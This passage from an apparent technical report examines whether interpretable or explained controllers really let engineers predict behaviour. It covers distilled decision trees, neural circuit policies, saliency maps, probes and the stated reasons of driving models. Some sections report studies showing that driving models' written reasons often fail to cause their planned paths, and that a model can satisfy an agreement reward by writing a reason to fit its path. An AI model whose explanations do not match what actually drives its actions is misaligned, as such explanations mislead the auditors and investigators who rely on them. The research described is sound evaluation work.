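Counting visits has a more serious safety problem, because a branch that handles an emergency is rarely used and so is among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic recognised that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. But this check can protect a branch only if the emergency occurs during the test episodes and removing the branch noticeably lowers the average reward. If an emergency arises once in 1,000 episodes and failing to handle it loses the whole episode's reward, removing the branch lowers the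 average by 0.1 percent.

### A tree that runs a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, June 2026) tests copying on a more realistic plant, a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 transmission lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Each line has a limit on how much power it can carry, and a line that stays overloaded may disconnect and shift its power onto others. To relieve a line, the controller can redirect power by changing how a substation connects its equipment. It has 219 such actions to choose from.

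The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps. Its reward favoured survival and spare capacity on the lines. To copy it, Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded its actions only in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. They recorded three actions for each state, and because the network chooses partly at random, the same state could appear with different actions. They then fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to these records.

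The finished tree had 100 leaves and a depth of 18. It chose the action the network ranked first in 78.3 percent of test states, and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees, had about 190,000 nodes but matched the network's first choice only 63.3 percent of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the contradictory answers reduced the forest's accuracy more than the small tree's.

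Each controller then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks. The tree and the forest each kept the grid running to the end in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for a controller that did nothing. The tree's average reward was 23 percent higher than the network's.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons why the tree can outperform the network it copies. The network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, so it sometimes picked a poor action when several looked similar. The tree always chooses the same action in the same state. It also learned only from stressed states, where the decisions matter. Making the network always take its top-ranked action would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness.

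The task was also simpler than a choice among 219 actions. The network mostly chose one of two actions, one at substation 8 and the other at substation 3, so the tree mainly has to determine when to use them. A single branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6 percent of the examples and leads to the action at substation 8.

The tree and the network relied on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured this by shuffling the values of one input at a time and checking how much each controller's predictions worsened. The network depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, above all line 11, while the tree depended most on how the equipment was connected. The tree's first test checks which of a substation's bars one element is attached to. By another measure, 14 of the tree's 20 most important inputs described connections and two described line loads.

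Operators think about switching in terms of connections, so they may find the tree easier to check than a controller that reacts to loads. But the same connections can occur with very different loads, and a tree that relies mostly on connections may then respond wrongly. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure, and the problem was not visible in the episode's reward. In another episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time.

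Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate controller, not one certified as safe. They recommend filters that block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if a line failed, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions. The experiment used one small grid, and the tree failed to reach the end of 41 of 100 episodes.

### A copy is a new controller

If the network had stayed in charge of the grid, an operator reading the tree would have been wrong about the network's preferred action in more than one in five stressed states. If disagreements were independent, the tree and the network would agree on ten decisions in a row only about 9 percent of the time. After the first disagreement, a grid run by the tree and a grid run by the network would also be in different states, so agreement on the old states would matter less.

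The operator would also have learned the wrong reasons for the network's actions. The tree could show that a connection triggered the switch, even though the network had reacted to the load on line 11.

The difference can also make the copy worse than the original. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both had perfect scores in testing, but an automatic proof tool found that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. The network did not fail from that start, so testing the network could not have revealed the fault.

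A tree copied from a network is a different controller that began with the same training data. It does not explain the network, and engineers who want to use it have to test it from scratch.

### Neural circuit policies

Some researchers keep the neural network and try to make its parts understandable. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes one such network, which steers a car from camera images. Its design was inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

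A convolutional network, the usual type for images, first reduces each camera picture to 32 numbers. These feed 19 control neurons through 253 connections. Twelve of the neurons receive this input, six "command" neurons connect to one another and carry information from one moment to the next, and one outputs the steering command. Each neuron connects to only some of the others. According to Synced (2020), the control part was 970 times sparser than a competing LSTM, a common type of network.

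The neurons also differ from ordinary ones. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a fixed curve. Here each neuron has an activity x that changes continuously according to an equation, which Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference*, write for neuron i as

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(eᵢ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ σ(aⱼᵢyⱼ + bⱼᵢ)(eⱼᵢ − xᵢ).

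The first term pulls the neuron back to its resting value eᵢ at a rate gᵢ. Each term in the sum represents one synapse. The incoming signal yⱼ opens the synapse by a fraction σ between 0 and 1, and the open synapse pulls the neuron towards the synapse's target eⱼᵢ with a strength of up to gⱼᵢ. The parameters aⱼᵢ and bⱼᵢ determine how strong the signal must be to open the synapse.

Collecting the terms that contain xᵢ shows that the neuron moves towards its current target at a total rate of gᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼᵢσ(aⱼᵢyⱼ + bⱼᵢ). The time constant, which measures how slowly the neuron responds, is one divided by this rate. It changes with the incoming signals, so researchers call such neurons "liquid time-constant" neurons. For a neuron with a resting value of 0, a resting rate of 1 and a single synapse with strength 4 and target 1, the time constant is 1 when the synapse is closed and the neuron drifts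 towards 0. It falls to 0.2 when the synapse is fully open and the neuron moves towards 0.8.

A network of 19 such neurons is smaller than most, but nobody could simulate it by hand in a reasonable time. It has 1,069 adjustable numbers, four for each of its 253 synapses and three for each neuron. To find one steering command, a person would have to solve 19 linked equations and know the neurons' current activity, which depends on what the camera saw earlier.

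### The evidence for "interpretable" and "auditable"

Lechner and colleagues described their network as more interpretable than much larger ones. Hasani went further in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The claims rested mainly on three kinds of analysis:

- Saliency maps of the camera picture. Hasani reported that the network concentrated on the kerb and the horizon.
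- Records of each neuron's activity and time constant along a drive, which show for example that a neuron becomes active in left turns.
- Plots of each neuron's activity against the steering output, alongside the same plots for an LSTM.

The researchers also tested the networks' driving with increasing amounts of noise added to the input. The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded data but drove badly with noise, another case in which accuracy on recordings did not predict closed-loop behaviour. This test supports the claim that the small network is robust, but it does not show whether anyone can understand the network.

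The three analyses describe what the network did on past drives. None measures whether a person who has studied the neurons can predict the steering on a new road, or whether an auditor could find a fault by inspecting the network. A neuron that is active in left turns may cause the car to turn left, or it may follow another neuron that does. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change the neuron's activity and watch the steering.

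Farsang and colleagues, who included several of the original researchers, computed saliency maps from the convolutional network that processes the image. A further limitation of such maps is that they show what this network picks out but not how the 19 control neurons use it, although those neurons are the part that is supposed to be readable.

Later measurements partly supported the claims. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original network, compared neural circuit policies with five other small network designs by fitting decision trees to each neuron's activity. On a pendulum task and a simulated running robot, neural circuit policies had the shortest explanations and the clearest match between single neurons and single behaviours. On an image-based driving task, they again had the clearest match, but the GRU, a common type of network, had slightly shorter explanations.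 All these scores are proxies for interpretability, and the comparison involved no human participants.

Farsang and colleagues asked which makes the difference, the sparse wiring or the liquid neurons. They trained five networks to keep a car in its lane and drove each one in a realistic simulator, 125 times in summer and 125 times in winter. They measured interpretability by how closely the neurons' activity followed the curve of the road.

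| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Match with the road, summer / winter | Crashes under heavy noise, summer / winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid neurons, sparse wiring | 19 | 444 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| Liquid neurons, fully connected | 19 | 1,577 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| Simpler neurons, sparse wiring | 19 | 444 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| Simpler neurons, sparse wiring | 64 | 1,700 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
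| Simpler neurons, fully connected | 64 | 8,192 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

The first four networks never crashed without noise or at half the heavy noise level. The fully connected network of simpler neurons did by far the worst on both crashes and match with the road. The other networks ranked differently on the two measures. In summer, the network with the fewest crashes under heavy noise had the second-lowest match with the road.

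The match between neuron activity and the road's curvature is also weak evidence that a person can understand the network. All five networks learned to output the curvature, so one would expect many of their neurons to follow it. Neurons in the fully connected liquid network matched it at least as well as those in the sparse one, despite the fully connected network having more than three times as many synapses to trace. An ordinary correlation of 0.66 would leave more than half of a neuron's variation unexplained.

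The design has practical advantages that don't depend on anyone reading it. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*, a 2022 paper, reports a 200-kilobyte version that runs on a very small computer and steers a real drone towards a goal.

### What limits size and performance

Readable controllers do best when a few named inputs contain everything the controller needs. As tasks become harder, decision trees have to grow or lose performance. The table compares several trees with the networks they were trained to imitate. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the networks and reward scales differ between rows.

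| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, with named inputs | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Power grid | 100 leaves | 5,584 | 4,530 | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1,024 leaves | 236 | 262 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
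| Walking robot | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |

On the running robot, a tree needed thousands of leaves to nearly match its network, far more than anyone could keep in mind. A tree with about 1,000 leaves earned more than 40 percent less reward than a stronger network.

Part of the reason is that a tree testing one input at a time can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes. The cart-pole rule from the previous section adds the angle to half the angular velocity and checks the sign, so its boundary between "left" and "right" is a sloping line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number. If the boundary depends on four inputs and each needs ten steps, the staircase has roughly 1,000 (10³) pieces. This is why ICCTs put formulas in their leaves and Hu and colleagues use weighted sums in their conditions.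 But a sum over many inputs is hard to read. On the traffic task with several lanes, an ICCT with 16 leaves that used every input in every formula had 2,189 parameters.

Camera images make the problem much worse. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the tree 10,000 inputs, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. If the camera tilts and the image shifts by one pixel, every test in the tree applies to a different spot on the road, so the tree would need separate branches for the same scene in each position.

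The methods in this section therefore do not use images as input to the readable part of the controller. In Pong, the VIPER tree learned to imitate a network that took screen images as input, but the tree itself received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since a proof about the closed loop needs a model of the plant in terms of such quantities anyway. On a real road, however, a large neural network usually has to extract those quantities from images at present.

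Engineers can train the image network to output named quantities, like the gap in the braking example, and then measure how often each one is wrong. Neural circuit policies lack this advantage because the 32 numbers that reach the control neurons are unnamed. The features the image network picks out can also change with the conditions. In Farsang and colleagues' tests, the saliency maps highlighted the road surface in summer and the road's edges in winter. The control neurons had the same wiring in both seasons, so someone who read only the wiring would not have noticed the change.

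## Explanations added to opaque controllers

A network that drives from camera images is usually too large for a person to understand by reading it, and copying it into a decision tree produces a different controller. Many engineers therefore keep the network and add an explanation of its decisions. The explanation may be a map of the parts of the image that affected the action, a description of activity inside the network, or a reason in words.

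These explanations all imply causal claims that an experiment can test. If a car braked because of a pedestrian, removing only the pedestrian from the image should change what the car does. Safety depends on future decisions, and an explanation that passes this test for one decision can still be a poor guide to the next.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a controller's output. One way to compute it is to calculate, for each pixel p, the gradient ∂F/∂xₚ, which is the rate at which the controller's score F for an action changes with the pixel's value xₚ. Noise in the map can obscure the pattern, so a variant called SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 noisy copies.

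Another way to map which parts of an image affect a network's output is to alter a small region and measure how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) does this for networks that play Atari games. A program blurs a patch around one point and compares the network's output before and after. Repeating this across the image produces the map.

Gradient maps and blurring maps can disagree about the same decision. Suppose a car's braking score depends on the brightness b of one patch, where the brake lights of the car ahead appear, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−10(b − 0.5))). With the lights fully on, b is 1 and the score is 0.993. The gradient there is only 0.07, so dimming the lights slightly would hardly change the score, and the patch looks unimportant. If blurring lowers b to 0.3, the score falls to 0.12 and the patch looks crucial. Both maps are correct, but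 they differ because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness and blurring measures the effect of a large one.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing controllers. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the controller's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. For example, one paper claimed that a controller had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

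Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims, using versions of two games whose state they could edit. One was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Their results did not support a popular account that networks trained on this game learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map did light up around the tunnel, but if the account were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

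The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character, which suggested that the network used the score to find its way. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes reduced the network's reward by different amounts, but the score stayed about as bright on the map. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it mattered or how badly the network would play if the score were wrong.

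The data did not support the last claim, that enemies light up when they are close because the network has learned to avoid them, though it had seemed true to people watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness had no consistent relation to its distance, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

These experiments show that a pattern can look like a general strategy and fail when the scene shifts. They covered only two old games and one training method, so they do not show that every saliency map misleads. The maps also depend on artificial images. A photograph with one blurred patch is unlike anything the network was trained on, so its response may be a poor guide to how it handles real scenes.

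Suppose a car brakes and the saliency map is bright around a pedestrian on the left. An engineer can conclude that changing those pixels in that image would have changed the output, but not that the car will brake for a pedestrian on the right, or for the same pedestrian a second later. Atrey and colleagues recommend using a saliency map to form a falsifiable hypothesis, then editing the scene to test it.

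### Probes and plans inside a network

A saliency map shows how the network's action depends on its input image. Researchers also study activations, the numbers the network computes in between. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small formula trained to predict some fact from the activations. If a probe can predict a car's speed, the activations contain information about that speed. The network may not use this information when choosing an action, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

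The most complete work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained by trial and error, without a model of the game, plans ahead.

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A probe used these numbers to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own route. The probes did far better than ones that received only the board, so the network had evidently computed something about its future moves.

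To find out whether it used this information, the researchers built 200 puzzles in which the player could walk either a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box either way. The network normally takes the short route. A probe has a list of weights w for each answer it can give, such as "never" or "down", and the researchers added these weights to the activations g of particular squares:

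g′ = g + w.

Researchers added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the network take the longer walk in 98.8 percent of the puzzles and push the box the longer way in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random weights of similar size. The plan inside the network therefore influences the network's actions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar network in more detail. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel and concluded that 59 stored parts of the plan and 16 stored other things, such as the next move or the positions of targets. They found no pattern in the remaining 21.

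When researchers erased the information that the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent, so the channels outside the identified plan also matter somewhat. Editing the box-movement channels made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3 percent of attempts. Editing the player-movement channels did so in 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for a probe. The probes had partly relied on channels that merely varied with the plan.

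They also traced how the weights build the plan. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It puts negative values at obstacles, and these spread back along a path until a better path replaces it. Because the weights are the same for every puzzle, researchers can use this account to predict how the network will behave on puzzles nobody has tried. They predicted that strengthening the weights that extend paths would help with larger boards. After they multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

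The analysis also found a difference between what the training rewarded and what the network does. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so a perfect player would count steps. The network's plan does not record path length, and the network takes whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but an engineer would want to know if a controller for a physical plant followed the intended rule only most of the time.

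An engineer can learn much more about the next decision from an account like this than from a map, but the account covers only part of one network. That network is unusually convenient to study because each square of the board has its own place in the activations. Sokoban also has no noise, sensors or friction, so the state after a move always matches the network's prediction.

### Steering robots from the inside

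Vision-language-action models are much larger networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output a robot's movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the internal activity of two such models as they ran. This altered the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a real robot arm, without any retraining.

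That is causal evidence about the activity they changed, but it does not show how the rest of the network chooses a movement. Häon and colleagues write that methods for interpreting these models "fall far short of classical robotics pipelines", where engineers have explicit equations for how the arm moves.

Researchers often look for meaningful parts of such a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. They hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a study of five robot models in which researchers averaged the activity across positions in the input. They could still reconstruct the activations well, but they lost information that was critical for the action. A tool can therefore reproduce nearly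 all of a network's activity while missing information the robot needs to act correctly.

A controller can also have the right information and still act wrongly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover the link between the instruction and the scene more than 99 percent of the time. It concludes that the problem lies later, in the part of the model that produces the movement. An operator who read only the probes would have expected the robot to act correctly.

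### Reasons in words

A sentence is the most natural form of explanation for passengers. In September 2023, the British company Wayve launched LINGO-1, a model that comments on its driving and, as Smyth (2023) reported, can explain the reasoning behind its actions. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking* reports that the training data came from expert drivers who explained their actions aloud while driving on British roads, for example that they were slowing down because a car was merging into their lane.

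A model trained on these recordings, like the game-playing system trained on human players' explanations, learns to give explanations that sound human, but they may not match what caused its own steering to change.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo ties the words more closely to the driving. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), it produces its output in a fixed order. A language model first processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason, such as slowing down because the car in front has stopped. A separate decoder then plans about six seconds of driving. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures a and improves them in ten steps:

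a ← a + 0.1 · v(a, o, Reason),

where o stands for the images and motion, and v is a trained network that gives the direction of improvement.

The reason comes before the path, so the reason can influence the path. But v, which plans the path, also receives the observations o. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the decoder draws on the stored activity for the images, the car's motion and the prompt, as well as for the written reason. If the images already contain enough information to plan a path, v can learn to give the reason very little weight.

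The reasons used in training are also observers' judgements of why another driver acted. Human labellers watched two seconds of recorded driving and listed what might influence the driver. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. Keeping the two periods apart prevents labellers from citing events that had not happened yet. About a tenth of the data had human checks of this quality, while language models such as GPT-5 labelled recordings automatically.

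NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasons, good paths and agreement between the two. This raised its measure of agreement by 37 percent in relative terms. Training with reasons also appears to have improved planning accuracy, which was up to 12 percent higher in difficult cases than for a version that only produced paths.

However, agreement does not show that the reason caused the path. A model can satisfy the reward by predicting the path it will choose on other grounds and writing a reason to fit. The explanation would then always match the action, but changing the explanation would not change the action. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) says that Alpamayo's explanations enable "transparency and safety auditing", but an auditor could rely on them only if the path depended on the reason.

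### Changing the stated reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the paths planned by four driving models depend on the models' stated reasons. They kept the camera images the same and replaced each model's stated reason before it planned its path. One edit turned "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" into its mirror image. Others used a decision from a different scene or deleted the text.

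Any change of wording can slightly alter a network's output, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reason and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from that of the false reason. If the paraphrase moved the path by 0.2 metres on average and the false reason moved it by 0.8, they would count 0.6 metres as the effect of the meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

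The table shows results for three of the models on 349 real driving events. The first three numeric columns give the effect of each edit as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column compares the direction given in the unedited reason, left or right, with the side where the planned path ended.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Reason deleted | Stated side matched path |
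|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 4% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 2% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 14% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA nearly always drove the way it had stated, but deleting its stated reason changed the path more than reversing that reason did. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce both the words and the path, so they would agree without either causing the other. The fourth model, ORION, passes the planner a summary of its internal activity instead of the text. Giving ORION the opposite decision had no more effect than giving it a paraphrase.

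Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to edits that changed the meaning of its reason, but even reversing the stated decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reason changed the path little more than paraphrasing it did. The decoder can evidently plan much the same path without a reason, although a false one can shift the path.

The released version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't contradict NVIDIA's 37 percent figure. Alpamayo-1.5 had been, and its path responded more consistently to the meaning of the text, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the link between text and path. But its stated direction matched its path in only 46 percent of cases, about the same rate as a coin toss.

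That comparison may be too harsh. Many of Alpamayo's reasons describe small moves within a lane, and on a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly right will still end up on the left. The side where the path ends is therefore a better test for turns than for these small moves. If more of AutoVLA's stated directions were turns, that may partly explain its high score.

The researchers also erased objects cited in the model's explanations from the images, along with their shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new explanations never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that they depend on what is in the camera images. However, the planned path did not always change when the explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation was that it would nudge left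 because of another vehicle, but the planned path was nearly the same as before.

Studies using other methods reach similar conclusions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) argues that current training does not create a causal link between reasoning and planning, and that models learn shortcuts from other text in their input. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) examines models that reason about what else could have happened in videos of accidents. This reasoning changed which actions the models tended to choose but did little to ground those choices in what the videos showed, so it could influence an action and still be a poor guide to the danger on the road.

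### From one reason to the next decision

Even a completely faithful explanation covers only what mattered when the controller acted. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crossing and another car parked at the roadside. The car proceeds because the light is green. The pedestrian has no effect yet, but would if they stepped into the road. The parked car has no effect in either case.

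"Proceeding because the light is green" would correctly explain a car's decision to keep driving. The car's next decision may depend on a nearby pedestrian, but a correct explanation of the current one need not mention the pedestrian. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the car has detected the pedestrian and is ready to stop, or has not detected the pedestrian.

Chembu and colleagues built 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about the causes of a car's behaviour, for example whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than chance. The researchers also described changes to a scene and asked the models for a new path. Most models either overreacted or kept to their original path. Models that answered the questions better did not plan better, although the comparison covered only ten driving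 models and could have missed a moderate relation. A language model also helped produce the paths that were counted as correct.

A stated reason therefore supports a prediction of a model's next decision only if tests have shown that this model's actions depend on its reasons and that its reasons depend on the scene. For the models in these studies, an observer who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" should not assume that the car will slow for the next pedestrian.

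### Making the planner use the explanation

The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT published a different approach in *Nature* in September 2026. Their system, CW-Net, sits in the middle of an existing planner and turns the planner's internal activity into a set of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", each with a number for how strongly it is present. The last part of the planner uses these numbers to choose a path, so the description is an input to the decision rather than something a model is asked to produce about it.

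*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a final stage that acts only on numbers representing concepts. If the number for "close to cyclist" is 0.05, that stage uses 0.05, whatever is on the road. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" for this reason. Alpamayo's decoder, by contrast, can bypass the written reason and use the camera images directly.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov says its driving performance differs from the original planner's by less than 1 percent. The guarantee applies to the planner with CW-Net inside it. If a company let the original planner drive and only displayed the concepts, the display would describe a close copy of the planner that was driving.

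The guarantee also covers only the step from concepts to path. CW-Net is a neural network, and it can report a stopped vehicle where there is none. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that it misclassified some concepts, and that the researchers had tried it in a limited range of situations with one type of planner. The 100-leaf braking tree had the same weakness, since the distance it received could be wrong even though its rule was exact.

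An engineer can learn from one decision which concepts the planner used, and can expect it to choose similarly whenever those concepts have similar values. To predict what the planner will do at the next junction, the engineer must also know which values CW-Net will produce there.

### Debugging and accident investigation

An explanation can arguably be useful without predicting anything, as long as it suggests where to look and engineers can check the rest by experiment. In Motional's tests, an experimental car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the team removed it. CW-Net's display showed the concept for a stopped vehicle, although the road ahead was clear. The planner was reacting to a vehicle that did not exist, apparently because of its past training data. Tomov writes that this explanation helped the team understand, predict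 and eventually resolve the fault.

Removing the cone ruled out the obvious explanation, that the cone was the cause, but the engineers needed the display to find a better one.

A second case shows how an explanation can reveal a fault behind a good outcome. A car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But when the display showed little sign of a cyclist, the driver became more careful. As The Rundown explains, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information. The planner had been choosing unsafe paths, and a backup braking system had overridden them.

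Here one past decision did justify the conclusion that nobody should rely on this planner to avoid a cyclist next time. A faithful explanation is enough to expose a fault if it shows that the controller acted for a bad reason, but finding a good reason gives much weaker support for trusting the controller, because its next decision may have a different reason.

The limits on prediction matter less to accident investigators, who want to explain one past event, but they need the explanation to be faithful. If a model's path hardly depends on its written reasons, a log of those reasons could lead investigators to the wrong cause. Investigators who have the recorded camera images and the same version of the software could test for this as Manalu and colleagues did, by removing the object named in the log as the cause, running the model again and checking whether the path changes.

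## How well people predict behaviour from what they read

A readable controller or rule helps with assurance only if its readers draw correct conclusions from it, and researchers seldom check whether they do. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that called rules in temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time, interpretable or transparent. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Researchers usually rely on proxies that are easier to measure, such as leaf counts, though Ringer and Tokic accept that only user studies can show whether these reflect human understanding.

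The few existing experiments suggest that people can follow a single decision but often misjudge what a rule allows over many steps.

### Following one decision

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, compared a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network in an early user study and found statistically significant differences in interpretability. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) describes a study about a self-driving car in which participants rated text explanations as more usable than a decision tree, but the tree helped them more in predicting what the car would do.

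In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to trace four decisions through a tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's inputs were numbers that a neural network computed from the screen, with labels such as "feature 12". A participant could compare each number with its threshold and find the right action without knowing what the character was reacting to. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a forerunner of that study, set the same kind of task for 30 people with training in reinforcement learning.

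The 2026 study is also hard to interpret. Its questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts by testing feature 13. The 2025 tree tests those three features, so participants may have been reading the older tree. The printed tree is also cut to three levels for legibility, whereas the game scores come from the full tree.

Someone who could correctly predict each single action would still not know how an episode would turn out. On a spacecraft-landing task, Qian and colleagues copied one network in two ways, as a tree and as a set of weighted sums. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of states but earned 46 percent of the network's reward, while the weighted sums agreed with the network in 73 percent of states and earned 198 percent of its reward.

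### Judging everything a rule allows

Someone who approves a controller has to decide whether everything it might do is acceptable. Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, tested how well people can make this judgement using signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for specifying how measured quantities must behave over time.

Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a flag within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent. Let r be its distance from the nearest opponent and g its distance from the flag. In STL, the rule is

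G[0,30](r > 1) ∧ F[0,30](g = 0).

G means "always" and F means "at some point", in each case during the steps in square brackets, and ∧ means "and". If the first range were [0,20], the formula would look almost the same, but the agent could run into an opponent at step 25 and reach the flag at step 28 without breaking the rule. Most paths that obey this rule might still win, so a reader has to notice that at least one loses in order to reject it.

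Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults this kind of problem, based on a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. For each case, they saw a starting map and a rule for blue's movements, and decided whether the rule guaranteed a win, allowed plans that lose, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

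On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33 percent. But half of the rules in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

More often than not, participants approved both valid rules and rules that allowed blue to lose. For safety, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous rule through. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

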